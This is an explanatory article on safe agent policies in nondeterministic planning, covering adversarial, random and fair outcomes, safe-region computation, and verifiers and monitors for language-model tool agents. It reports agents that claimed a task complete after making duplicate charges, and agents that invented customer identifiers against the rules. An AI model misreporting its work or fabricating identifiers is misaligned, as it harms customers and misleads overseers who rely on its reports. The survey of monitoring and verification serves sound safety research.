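# What a safe agent policy means when outcomes are adversarial, random or fair

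## Policies, outcomes and three ways to read uncertainty

A policy is a rule that specifies which action an agent takes in each state, or after each history of states. In automated planning, the field that studies how machines can choose actions ahead of time, a policy is safe if following it never leads to a state that the designer has ruled out. When an action can have several outcomes, whether a policy is safe also depends on what we assume determines the outcome.

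A designer can assume that an opponent always picks the outcome that is worst for the agent, that the outcome is random with fixed odds, or only that every possible outcome will eventually occur if the agent keeps trying. The same policy can work under one of these assumptions and fail under another. Researchers in planning and in model checking (the automatic verification of hardware and software designs) worked out the differences long before language models began using payment systems, databases and email. Those agents now face the same problem daily, since a tool call that times out is an action with several possible results.

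### States, actions and runs

Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, use the standard model, which has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. The agent can take only some of these actions in a given state. For each state s and available action a, a transition function gives a nonempty set T(s, a) of possible next states. If this set has more than one member, the action is nondeterministic in that state. A run begins in one of one or more initial states.

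Suppose an agent that handles complaints for an online shop has to refund a customer once. We can model this with three states: *owed*, *paid once* and *paid twice*. The agent submits the refund to a payment tool. If the tool either sends the money once or does nothing, T(owed, submit) = {paid once, owed}. If it can also send the money twice, we add *paid twice* to the set. The set lists the possible outcomes but not how often each occurs.

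In Schmalz and Jain's version, a policy maps each state to one action. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2020), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, let the choice depend on the whole sequence of states so far. The difference is smaller than it looks because a state can record the relevant history. For example, the rule "try three times, then call a colleague" needs a count of attempts, so the designer can either let the policy depend on the history or include the count in the state.

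A run is one sequence of states and actions that can occur when the agent follows the policy. Removing every action the policy does not choose leaves a graph whose paths are the runs, so whether the policy is safe depends on those paths.

The uncertainty can come from any source, including other actors. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (Jensen and Veloso, 2000) models a robot that has to lift a block to position 3 while a baby may hit it at any step. A hit can break the robot, which then can't move the block. The planner controls only the robot, so the model represents the baby's behaviour as extra possible next states, just as it would represent a slipping gripper or a dropped network connection.

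### Avoidance and goal-reaching

A specification can include two different kinds of requirement. Avoidance means that no run ever enters a fail state, such as *paid twice*. Schmalz and Jain use "safe" to mean only this, and they call a state unsafe if every policy the agent could follow from there has at least one run that enters a fail state. Goal-reaching means that every run eventually reaches a goal state, here *paid once*.

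Avoidance alone is easy, since an agent that never submits anything will never pay twice, but that agent also never completes the customer's task. Most real tasks therefore combine the two requirements, and it helps to consider them separately because they fail in different ways.

In model checking, avoidance is a safety property and reaching a goal is a liveness property. The terms go back to a 1977 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both for infinite runs, where a run that stops is taken to repeat its last state forever. A property is the set of runs that satisfy it. It is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it.

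In the refund example, a violation of the avoidance requirement always shows in a finite run, at the moment the second payment goes out. Recovering the money later does not change the fact that the run passed through *paid twice*. A finite run usually cannot show that the agent will never reach the goal. After a hundred failed submissions, the next could still succeed, so no log of failed submissions, however long, proves that the agent would never have paid. The exception is a dead end, a state from which the model contains no path to the goal. If the run enters one, anyone with the model can see that the goal can no longer be reached.

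Adding a deadline turns a liveness property, such as "the customer gets the refund eventually", into a safety property, such as "the customer gets the refund within five days". The second is a safety property because it is violated as soon as the fifth day ends without a refund.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "refund the customer exactly once" combines "never pay twice" with "eventually pay". To prove avoidance, one looks for a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove goal-reaching, one looks for a quantity that shrinks with every step and cannot shrink for ever, such as the number of tasks left on a list. An agent that simply resubmits after each failure has no such quantity, because it is in the same position after the tenth failed attempt as after the first.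 A proof that it eventually reaches the goal therefore depends on an assumption about the payment tool.

### Three readings of the same outcomes

The tools for stating such assumptions came from model checking. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recount in *Model Checking* how one group in the United States and another in France independently developed the method in the early 1980s. An engineer supplies a finite graph of the system's states and a claim in temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always" and "eventually". A program then searches the whole graph to check the claim. If the claim is false, most model checkers return a counterexample, a run on which it fails. Clarke considers these counterexamples invaluable for debugging complex systems.

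In the late 1990s, planning researchers began using the method to search for a policy whose runs would all pass, rather than to check a finished system. The first planner of this kind, MBP, appeared in 1997. Jensen and Veloso explain that it encoded sets of states as compact diagrams of Boolean functions, so it did not have to list states one at a time. Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso, in *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, used MBP to find plans that reach the goal regardless of nondeterminism. *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Traverso, 1999) gave a formal account of plans that retry until they succeed. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) is the reference point for most later work. It defined weak plans, which have some chance of success, as well as strong and strong cyclic plans, and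 gave algorithms for all three. The definitions have stayed in use longer than the software. *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (Pereira, Pereira and colleagues, 2022) uses essentially the same ones for a planner that works on quite different principles.

Under the first reading, an opponent sees the state and the agent's action, then picks the most damaging outcome in T(s, a). Planning becomes a two-player game, and a policy is good enough only if it wins against every sequence of picks. For goal-reaching tasks, this means a strong policy, which reaches the goal within a bounded number of steps whatever outcomes occur. *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis* (D’Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina, 2018) describes strong policies as the special case in which all runs are finite and free of loops. The opponent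 does not have to be real, since this reading only requires a guarantee that depends on nothing but the list of possible outcomes. Planners can compute a policy with that guarantee by working backwards from the goal or from the fail states.

Under the random reading, outcomes follow known probabilities instead of an opponent's choices. In a Markov decision process, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The designer can ask how likely a double payment is and compare the answer with a risk limit, the highest probability of reaching a fail state that the specification allows. An event happens almost surely if it has probability one, though exceptional runs may exist. For example, a coin tossed forever almost surely shows heads at some point, even though endless tails is a possible run. This reading requires numerical probabilities, which Aminof and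 colleagues point out are sometimes unavailable, hard to estimate or subject to change.

Fairness assumes, without using probabilities, that an action repeated forever in the same state produces each of its outcomes infinitely often. The corresponding policy is strong-cyclic, meaning that it may loop, but the agent can still reach the goal by following it from any state it can enter. D'Ippolito and colleagues observe that the early definitions described the structure of such policies without stating what must be true of the world for them to work, and their paper states that condition. When the task is only to reach a goal, a policy with finite memory succeeds under fairness exactly when it succeeds with probability 1 under random outcomes, whatever the probabilities, provided that no listed outcome has probability zero. This result was already known, and Aminof and colleagues prove it again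 for completeness.

That agreement applies to goals and does not mean that fairness makes an action harmless. Fairness rules out runs in which luck stays bad for ever, but any finite sequence of bad luck can still occur at the start of a run. It therefore gives no protection against an outcome that does its damage on the first attempt. Under fairness, an agent that repeated a dangerous action for ever in the same state would also be certain to reach the dangerous outcome.

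### Three policies for one refund

The refund agent can follow one of three policies. Under Policy A, it resubmits the refund to a payment tool that has duplicate protection. Each attempt pays the customer with probability 0.9 and does nothing with probability 0.1. Under Policy B, it resubmits to a tool without that protection. Each attempt pays once with probability 0.9, does nothing with probability 0.099, and pays twice with probability 0.001. Under Policy C, the agent hands the case to a clerk, who always pays the next day. The agent stops once the shop has paid. The figures are illustrative.

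| Policy | Possible results of one step | Strong? | Strong-cyclic? | Can it pay twice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: resubmit with duplicate protection | paid once 0.9; still owed 0.1 | No | Yes | No |
| B: resubmit without it | paid once 0.9; still owed 0.099; paid twice 0.001 | No | No | Yes; acceptable only if the specification tolerates some risk |
| C: hand over to the clerk | paid once, the next day | Yes | Yes | No |

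Policy A satisfies avoidance on every reading, because none of its runs contains a double payment. But it is not strong, because it may never reach the goal: an opponent could choose "nothing happened" every time and leave the customer waiting forever. From *owed*, the goal is always one successful attempt away, so anyone who assumes fairness, or a fixed probability of success above zero, can rely on the policy to reach it.

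Like A, policy B is not strong, because "nothing happened" can recur forever. B differs from A by one outcome, *paid twice*, which has a probability of 0.001. No path leads from that outcome to the goal, so B is not strong cyclic. Treating outcomes as random rather than adversarial does not help if the risk must be exactly zero. Any finite run that the model allows has positive probability, so a zero limit rules out the same policies as an opponent would. B becomes a candidate only when somebody sets a risk limit above zero and can justify the 0.001 figure.

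Policy C gets the best marks but takes a day longer. Its guarantee depends on the word "always" in the clerk's description. If the clerk sometimes forgets, the set of next states gains a second member, *owed*, and Policy C is no longer strong, even though the agent behaves the same way. A guarantee depends on the model behind it because the opponent in the first reading can choose only among outcomes that the designer listed.

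The line between Policies A and B is also less firm in practice than in the table. Duplicate protection usually relies on an idempotency key, a label the agent attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat and carry it out at most once. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor et al., 2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a coarse time stamp, and sends it with every attempt at the same operation. The agent has to keep the key between attempts. If it recomputed the key later, the time stamp could differ, the service would treat the request as new, and Policy A would become Policy B. Where a service does not support keys, the paper falls back on checking whether the payment went through before trying again, and it acknowledges that this leaves a small window in which concurrent attempts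 can still produce duplicates.

An agent may not know which kind of tool it has. Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has a field called idempotentHint that lets a tool's developer declare that repeated calls have no further effect. The default is "false", and the specification treats the field as a hint. If a developer wrongly set it to "true", an agent relying on it would run Policy B while believing it was running Policy A.

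### What the agent can see

The definitions above all assume that the agent knows which state it is in, which planners call full observation. After a failed attempt, it knows that nothing happened, and after a double payment, it knows that it paid twice. *Strong Planning under Partial Observability* (Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, 2006) starts from the premise that planning domains are rarely fully observable.

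Payment tools certainly are not. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine language models in LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services that sometimes fail. A repeated refund is harmless in this sandbox, so the counterpart of the double refund is a double charge. When a request times out, the agent sees the same message whether the request never ran, ran but its reply was lost, or is still on its way. The service's records show whether the request has run, but if it hasn't, the agent can't tell from them whether it still will.

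Li proves that no amount of checking closes this gap when the service offers no keys. The proof compares a world in which the timed-out request never runs with one in which it runs after a long delay. A policy that acts only on observations and always completes the task in the first world within some time T must resend the request before T. If the delay in the second world exceeds T plus the time the records take to update, the agent observes exactly the same things up to T, so it resends the request there too. When the original request later runs, the charge goes through a second time. If the agent knew an upper limit on the delay, it could wait that long and then check, but few services publish such a limit.

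The experimental results are consistent with the proof. Frontier models told to do everything exactly once duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes when only the reply was lost, and in 56% when the request was still in flight. Across all models and settings, in 90% of the episodes that contained a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed without noticing that it had entered the fail state.

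With an idempotency key, an agent can safely resend a request under the same key until the service acknowledges it, whether the first attempt failed, succeeded or is still in transit. Policy A therefore keeps its avoidance guarantee even when the agent cannot see which of these happened. When Li changed the sandbox so that every write accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In each remaining duplicate, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the retry.

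*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) turns the same reasoning into a test for a single decision. A retry is justified only if it carries a valid key or if the original attempt has ended without effect in every hidden world that fits what the agent has seen. A "not found" record fits three worlds in their simulator, and an unprotected retry creates a duplicate in two of them. They replay each decision in all three, which exposes lucky guesses. In one condition, the prompt mentioned an extra, invalid key under the label "Candidate recovery key", and the model GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions. The task was finished correctly in 41 of the replays of those 40 decisions. A score based on final results would have counted all 41 as good recoveries, but 11 came from unjustified retries that happened to land in the world where the original attempt had failed.

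The rule in *RetryBench* is a small instance of how planning theory generally treats hidden states. The agent keeps track of the set of states it could be in, and a strong plan has to succeed from all of them. This takes a great deal of computation. With full observation, deciding whether a suitable policy exists can take time exponential in the size of the problem's description. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) showed that with partial observation, finding a plan that succeeds with probability 1 is complete for doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

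A designer can avoid that difficulty by merging situations that the agent cannot tell apart into one state and listing every outcome that any of them allows. How much this loses depends on how the uncertainty is read. If an opponent chooses the outcomes, the merged model is only pessimistic, and a policy that avoids the fail states in the model also avoids them in reality. If outcomes are random, their probabilities may no longer be constant. The 0.001 in Policy B, for example, would depend on how many earlier requests were still in flight. Merging causes the most trouble when outcomes are assumed to be fair. Suppose that some customers have closed their bank accounts and the agent cannot see which. "Owed, account open" and "owed, account closed" then become a single state in which submitting a refund sometimes works. Fairness implies that the refund will eventually succeed if the agent keeps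 trying, but for a customer with a closed account every attempt will fail.

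## Treating every outcome as an opponent's choice

Planning against an opponent is a demanding test, but a policy that passes it keeps its guarantee however the outcomes are actually determined, as long as the designer has listed every possible outcome. Whether a payment tool is hostile, random or merely unreliable, it can then only produce runs that the designer has already checked.

The list needs no probabilities. Aminof and colleagues mention a robot that meets an unexpected obstacle, and the designer may have no data on how often that happens. Even where records exist, estimating the rate of a rare harm takes a lot of data. If a shop's logs showed 3,000 independent submissions and no double payment, the shop could conclude with 95% confidence only that the double-payment rate is below about one in a thousand. An update to the payment tool could change that rate the next day.

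Past frequencies are even less useful against an attacker. Someone who profits from double refunds will look for a way to trigger them, and once they find one, an outcome that was rare in the logs becomes common.

The worst-case reading also covers outcomes that depend on each other in ways the designer does not know. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) discusses a robot whose designer is unsure what its pick-up action does. Repeated attempts will then either all fail or all succeed, whereas with random failures each new attempt improves the odds. If a refund attempt fails with probability 0.1, three independent attempts all fail with probability 0.001. But if one hidden cause, such as a closed bank account, decides all three, the probability is still 0.1. A designer who plans against an opponent does not need to know which figure is right, because the policy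 must allow for three failures in either case.

### Why the readings agree on avoidance

An opponent sounds like a much stricter assumption than fairness or chance, so one would expect it to rule out policies that the other two allow. For avoidance it rules out none. Take any policy, and suppose that every listed outcome has a probability above zero. If one of these statements is true of the policy, all three are:

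- no opponent can bring about a run that enters a fail state;
- no fair run enters a fail state;
- the probability of entering a fail state is zero.

The first statement implies the other two, since it means that no run enters a fail state. For the other direction, suppose that some run enters a fail state after a finite number of steps, n. We can keep those n steps and continue the run by rotating through the outcomes: each time the agent takes action a in state s, the next outcome in T(s, a) occurs, and after the last one the rotation starts again. If the agent takes a in s infinitely often, every outcome in T(s, a) then occurs infinitely often. Fairness only restricts what happens infinitely often, so the first n steps cannot affect it. The whole run is therefore fair, and it enters a fail state.

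The first n steps also have a positive probability. It is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ of the probabilities of the individual outcomes (times that of the initial state, if there are several possible initial states), and a finite product of positive numbers is positive. This holds even if the probabilities change from one attempt to the next, as long as none is zero.

Model checkers have long relied on this fact. RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Fairness in LTL Model checking* state that fairness assumptions are irrelevant for safety properties if they are realizable, meaning that the run can always continue in a fair way. The rotation achieves this. Schmalz and Jain similarly argue that an opponent who wants to reach a fail state does so in finitely many steps, and so never has a reason to break fairness by trapping the agent in a loop.

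They also use this fact to turn an avoidance problem into a goal-reaching one. They add an imaginary goal as a possible outcome of every action outside the fail states, and they make each fail state lead only to itself. Under fairness, an agent that avoids the fail states eventually reaches the imaginary goal, because it keeps getting chances to. An agent that can enter a fail state can get stuck there and never reach the goal. A planner written for fair outcomes can therefore solve avoidance problems against an opponent.

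The argument does not apply to reaching the goal, because the only runs on which a policy fails to reach it may be endless ones. An opponent can make every attempt fail forever under Policy A, which resubmits with duplicate protection, even though that endless run is unfair and has probability zero.

The three readings also differ when the specification tolerates some risk. Let q be the probability that Policy B, which resubmits without duplicate protection, ever pays twice. Under the random reading, each attempt pays twice with probability 0.001 and leaves the agent where it started with probability 0.099, so q = 0.001 + 0.099q, which gives q = 1/901. A shop with a risk limit of one in 500 could accept this policy. The adversarial and fair readings can't express such a limit because they treat a probability of one in 901 the same as one in two.

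### Computing the safe region

Since all three readings allow the same policies for avoidance, a designer can compute once, for all of them, from which states harm is still avoidable. These states form the safe region. The computation works backwards from the fail states:

1. Mark every fail state as unsafe.
2. Call an action dangerous in a state if at least one of its possible outcomes is marked.
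3. Mark a state as unsafe if all the actions available there are dangerous.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new state qualifies.

The procedure stops because there are finitely many states and no state loses its mark. It also gives the right answer. In a marked state that is not a fail state, every action has an outcome that was marked earlier. An opponent who always picks such an outcome reaches a fail state after finitely many steps, because each state reached was marked earlier than the one before. In an unmarked state, at least one action has only unmarked outcomes. An agent that always takes such an action stays in unmarked states forever, and none of them is a fail state.

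Schmalz and Jain write the same idea as an equation. Let V(s) be 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Then V(s) = 1 for every fail state, and for every other state

V(s) = min over available actions a of [ max over s′ in T(s, a) of V(s′) ].

The maximum is the opponent's choice of the worst outcome, and the minimum is the agent's choice of the best action. Setting V(s) = 1 everywhere also satisfies the equation, so the equation alone does not determine V. The computation therefore has to start with 1 at the fail states and 0 elsewhere, and change a 0 to a 1 only when the equation requires it.

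The procedure finishes almost at once in the three-state refund model, so a slight change to the unprotected tool makes the example more useful. Suppose the tool cannot pay twice immediately but can queue two payment requests that nobody can withdraw. When the queue runs, both payments usually go out, though one may bounce.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| owed | submit with duplicate protection | paid once, owed |
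| owed | submit without it | paid once, owed, two queued |
| owed | hand over to the clerk | paid once |
| two queued | wait | paid once, paid twice |
| paid once | stop | paid once |
| paid twice | stop | paid twice |

The procedure starts by marking *paid twice* as unsafe. The only action in *two queued* is to wait, which can lead to *paid twice*, so *two queued* is marked too. This makes it dangerous to submit without protection in *owed*. But the other two actions in *owed* lead only to *owed* or *paid once*, so *owed* stays unmarked and the procedure ends. In the equation, the three actions in *owed* have maxima 0, 1 and 0, so V(owed) = 0.

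The refund agent therefore makes its mistake before any money has moved. Schmalz and Jain call such a decision a fault, meaning that it can take the agent from a state where it could certainly avoid harm to one where it can't. The result also gives the designer a complete list of permitted actions. An agent that starts in *owed* avoids double payment exactly when it never submits without protection. A shield can enforce that list while the agent works, by checking each action before the agent carries it out and replacing any it classifies as unsafe.

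If the shop removed duplicate protection and dismissed the clerk, the only remaining action in *owed* would be dangerous, so *owed* would be unsafe. Adding a "do nothing" action would make it safe again.

Schmalz and Jain adapt a linear-time version of this computation from reachability games, in which one player tries to reach certain states and the other tries to prevent it. It handles each unsafe state once and looks up the actions that can lead to it. In the worst case, the running time is proportional to the number of available actions, summed over all states, times the largest number of outcomes an action can have. They still find it unusable in practice because typical problems contain too many unsafe states, and they prefer to search forward from the state in question.

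### Building a strong policy

A similar backward computation finds strong policies, but it starts from the goal. Jensen and Veloso describe it using the strong preimage of a set of states, which contains every state with at least one action whose outcomes all lie in the set. The planner begins with the goal states and repeatedly adds the strong preimage of the set it has built so far. For each state it adds, it records the action that qualified the state. It succeeds when the set includes all initial states and fails if it runs out of states to add before then.

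The agent reaches the goal in at most k steps from any state that joins in round k, because the action recorded for that state always leads to a state that joined earlier. If the process stops before the set includes every starting state, every action in every remaining state has an outcome outside the set. An opponent can keep choosing those outcomes and prevent the agent from ever reaching the goal, so no strong policy exists. Cimatti and colleagues, who introduced the procedure, describe it as correct, complete and optimal, where optimal means that the plan has the fewest steps in the worst case. The planner achieves this by adding states round by round.

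The worst-case number of steps, D(s), satisfies an equation much like the one for the safe region. D(s) is 0 at the goal, and elsewhere it is 1 plus the minimum over actions of the maximum of D(s′) over each action's outcomes. For Policy A this gives D(owed) = 1 + max(0, D(owed)), which no finite number satisfies. In the procedure, resubmitting could add *owed* to the set only if *owed* were already in it. Policy C hands the case to the clerk, which can only lead to *paid once*, so *owed* joins in the first round and D(owed) = 1.

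If a task has both a goal and fail states, the designer should compute the safe region first and delete the dangerous actions. Otherwise the planner might reach the goal by passing through a fail state, for example by paying twice and then recovering the money.

The shop could also use a policy in which the agent submits with duplicate protection up to three times and then calls the clerk, with the state recording how many attempts remain. With no attempts left, the clerk settles the matter in one step. With one left, a submission leads either to the goal or to the state with none left, so the bound is two steps. With three left, it is four. This policy is strong, and if failures are independent, the earlier figures imply that it pays through the tool in 99.9% of cases. The planner would still return Policy C if the clerk is available from the start, because it counts only steps, and Policy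 C takes one in the worst case rather than four. That count does not account for the day the clerk takes.

Jensen and Veloso give a sharper example of this pessimism. An agent can reach the goal by a route of n steps that always work, or try a shortcut that can get there in one step but might in principle loop forever. Their strong and strong-cyclic planners both choose the long route, however likely the shortcut is to succeed. Jensen and Veloso conclude that such plans suit domains where reaching the goal has the highest priority.

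### Restricting the opponent when no strong policy exists

In many tasks, a planner that treats every outcome as an opponent's choice finds no policy. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) gives the example of a robot that cannot be sure of completing its task because objects may keep slipping from its hand. Planners that accept loops under fairness can handle this case, but not every case. In Jensen and Veloso's robot-and-baby example from the previous section, one blow from the baby can break the robot permanently, so no policy can guarantee the goal even under fairness.

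In *Fault Tolerant Planning*, Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004) observe that normally no action is guaranteed to succeed, but most failures are infrequent. They therefore give each action one intended outcome and a set of failure outcomes, and look for plans that work as long as no more than n failures occur in a run. They call these failures faults, meaning malfunctions rather than bad decisions by the agent. For example, an aircraft with two engines can recover from the loss of one.

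They find such plans by adding a counter to the state. The counter starts at 0 and goes up by one at each failure, and once it reaches n, only intended outcomes remain possible. The usual strong-planning procedure then runs unchanged on the enlarged model. Policy A becomes strong under any such bound. With n = 2, for example, the tool can fail to act at most twice, so the customer gets paid by the third submission.

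Domshlak (2013), in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, shows how the plan changes with the bound on failures. A robot has to drive across a small map on which some roads can give it a flat tyre. It starts without a spare, but it can pick one up at each of two places. If it plans for no failures, it drives straight to its destination. If it plans for one, it stops to pick up a spare on the way. If it plans for two, it first collects a spare from the other place, then comes back for the second before taking the risky roads. Each increase in the bound adds steps to the plan, and a designer can decide how much protection is worth the extra steps.

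Domshlak also proves that bounding the number of failures makes planning easier. When each action has one intended outcome and the bound is constant, deciding whether a plan exists is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. In the worst case, this is no harder than ordinary planning, where every action has one outcome.

A bound on failures can enlarge the safe region because it excludes runs with too many failures. Fairness can never do this, because it leaves every finite run possible. The choice of n is therefore a safety decision. In the queue example, submitting without protection looks safe with n = 0, because the tool never puts a second request in the queue. With n = 1 it is dangerous, because the tool can duplicate the request once and the queue, operating normally, then pays twice.

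Choosing the bound also requires the probabilities that the designer hoped to avoid. If attempts fail independently with probability 0.1, more than two failures in a row occur once in a thousand refunds. If the customer's account is closed, every attempt fails, so any bound is wrong. An attacker who can cause two failures can often cause a third.

A more general way to restrict the opponent is to state what the environment will do. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) defines an environment assumption as a set of strategies that the environment might follow. The agent's policy has to reach the agent's goal against every strategy in the set, but not against any others. The set must contain at least one strategy, because with none to test against, every policy would count as a solution.

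They usually write the assumption as a temporal logic formula, which the environment must be able to make true whatever the agent does. "The customer eventually gets the refund" doesn't qualify, because an agent that never submits the refund makes it false. "Of any three submissions in a row, at least one succeeds" qualifies, because the payment tool can make it true however the agent behaves. Under this second assumption, Policy A is strong and pays within three attempts.

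The condition ensures that the environment can always satisfy the assumption, so the agent cannot force the assumption to be false. Without it, a policy could satisfy "if the assumption holds, the agent reaches its goal" by making the assumption false, leaving the agent with neither a reliable model of the world nor the goal. Aminof and colleagues prove that a policy that reaches the goal under a valid assumption exists exactly when a policy for the "if" sentence exists. Designers can therefore use existing software for solving the "if" problem to solve the problem of reaching the goal under a valid assumption.

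The definition covers several kinds of planning. If the assumption places no restriction on the environment, the environment is the original opponent. Fairness is also a valid assumption, since the environment can satisfy it by rotating through the outcomes. Planning under this general definition can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the planning domain and doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas for the assumption and the goal.

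A stated assumption has a practical advantage over a plain list of outcomes because somebody can check it. The shop can ask the payment company whether it guarantees one success in three attempts and can watch the logs for violations, but it can't get such a guarantee from an attacker.

### When blocking unsafe actions is not enough

A system that only blocks bad actions may be safe but useless. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language-model agents on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The agent talks to a simulated user and calls tools that change a database, and it completes the task if the database ends up in the right state.

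The experiment compared three designs. In the first, the model called tools directly. In the second, it planned, proposed an action, and then acted as a verifier that could reject the proposal. The third added the domain's explicit safety rules to the verifier's instructions. After a rejection, the agent could revise its proposal, with up to three attempts per turn. If all three were rejected, the system carried out the last one anyway. The experiment used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. With three repetitions of every task, there were 2,970 episodes in total.

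A separate audit script checked for three kinds of violation: changing data before checking the user's identity, making an irreversible change without the user's confirmation, and using invented identifiers. A completed task with any violation counted as an unsafe success.

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of proposals that broke the rules. Safe successes nevertheless stayed below 5% in most settings. The results for the simplest design and for the one with explicit rules look like this:

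| Model and domain | Direct calls: safe / unsafe success | Verifier with rules: safe / unsafe success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% / 22.7% | 0.0% / 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% / 21.2% | 0.6% / 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% / 28.0% | 4.7% / 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% / 2.3% | 2.9% / 2.6% |

Agents seldom recovered from a block. With the rules in the verifier, GPT-OSS-20B completed about 21% of the airline episodes in which an action was blocked. In retail, agents never recovered after a block for breaking a safety rule, though GPT-OSS-20B had only three such blocks. The agents with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

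The name "verifier tax" fits the extra tokens better than the low number of safe successes. Safe successes were just as rare without a verifier, and for GLM-4-9B in the airline domain the verifier increased them. Episodes with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither. Safe successes were therefore rare mostly because the models could rarely do the tasks within the rules, even without a verifier.

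GPT-OSS-20B reached the 94% rate in the retail domain, but nearly all of its successes there still contained a violation. If the verifier missed only 6% of bad proposals, an agent would need to make dozens of them in an episode for a miss to be that common, so the verifier and the audit probably did not catch the same violations. Most of the violations were invented identifiers. In one episode without a verifier, the user declined to give personal details and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, which the tool accepted. Sah and colleagues note that verifiers working from text alone have difficulty establishing where an identifier came from, and they propose a program that checks whether each one appeared in an earlier tool result.

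Both models are small, and larger ones may recover better. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, rates the certainty of the finding "Very Low" because it comes from one unreplicated study in one narrow domain. But the review also cites a benchmark on which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while respecting all safety constraints. A second benchmark showed a much smaller gap for an agent designed with safety in mind, which suggests the gap depends on how the agent works.

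Planning theory suggests the same remedy, which is to also give the agent a plan that reaches the goal using only permitted actions. A verifier that only blocks actions keeps the agent inside the safe region but gives it no route to the goal. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes such a plan before the agent calls any tool. A language model writes the plan as a small program with branches, and a proof tool called Dafny checks that each call meets the tool's stated requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck halfway, and that every possible execution follows the domain's rules. If a check fails, the model gets the diagnosis and tries again.

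For example, an airline may require the agent to check that a passenger has not yet flown before it cancels a reservation. If a plan looks up the booking, checks its age and then cancels it, Dafny rejects the plan before the reservation is changed, because the plan never checks whether the passenger has flown. During execution, a monitor also checks each call and blocks any that would break a rule. After a block, the agent can look for another option in the remaining steps of its plan.

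The plan covers duties that a monitor cannot enforce by blocking calls. For example, one benchmark requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor can block a forbidden write, but no single call violates this duty. Soteria checks before the run that every path to a successful end includes the reading step.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks with four models. Soteria broke no rules in any run, while each of the four comparison systems broke rules in every setting. On average, Soteria completed 1.7 times as many tasks within the rules as the best alternative. With Claude Opus 4.6, it reached 88.0% on airline tasks and 90.4% on retail tasks, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% for the best alternatives.

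They also added the parts of the system one at a time on the airline tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash and an unchecked plan, the agent completed 32% of tasks within the rules. Checking the plan left that figure unchanged, reusable sub-plans raised it to 38%, and the monitor raised it to 62%. The share of tasks the agent completed, whether or not it followed the rules, stayed at 62% when the monitor began blocking actions. The two comparison systems that used a monitor without a plan did worse, reaching 36% and 26% within the rules with the same model.

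The perfect record is measured against rules that He and colleagues wrote down themselves. A language model drafted the formal rules, and people then spent a few hours per benchmark checking them. They corrected some and added others while auditing the results. The plans also raised the cost of the conversational tasks, from $0.32 to about $0.80 per airline task with Claude Opus 4.6. Soteria completed only 9.3% to 18.6% of the long, complicated office tasks in the third benchmark, depending on the model. A plan may also end by refusing the request, so the checks do not guarantee that the customer gets what they asked for.

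Soteria's proofs restrict the opponent too, since they assume that every tool behaves as described. If a tool returns a result that contradicts its description, the system aborts the run because its checks on the plan no longer apply.

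## Assuming that repeated actions eventually show every outcome

Many useful tasks involve repeating an action until it works. *Principles of AI Planning* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2014) uses the example of hitting a coconut until it breaks to show the limits of strong policies. Any blow may leave the coconut intact, so no fixed number of blows is certain to be enough. Their other example is building a house of cards, where a failure can send the builder back to the start.

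A planner that treats every outcome as an opponent's choice rejects every policy that may retry without limit. If the shop has no clerk and the payment company doesn't guarantee a limit on failures, the planner finds no solution, even though Policy A, which resubmits the refund with duplicate protection, would pay almost every customer within a few attempts. Traverso motivated the definition of strong-cyclic policies with realistic tasks that need this kind of trial and error. These policies may loop but may not enter dead ends, which excludes Policy B, the version without duplicate protection.

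### What fairness requires

Recall that T(s, a) is the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action a in state s. A run is fair if the following holds for every s, every a and every s′ in T(s, a):

□◇(s ∧ a) → □◇(s ∧ a ∧ ○s′)

Here □◇ means "infinitely often" and ○ means "in the next state". The condition is that if the agent takes a in s infinitely often, then each possible next state follows infinitely often. It does not restrict an action that the agent takes only finitely often, so a run in which the agent gives up after a hundred failures is fair.

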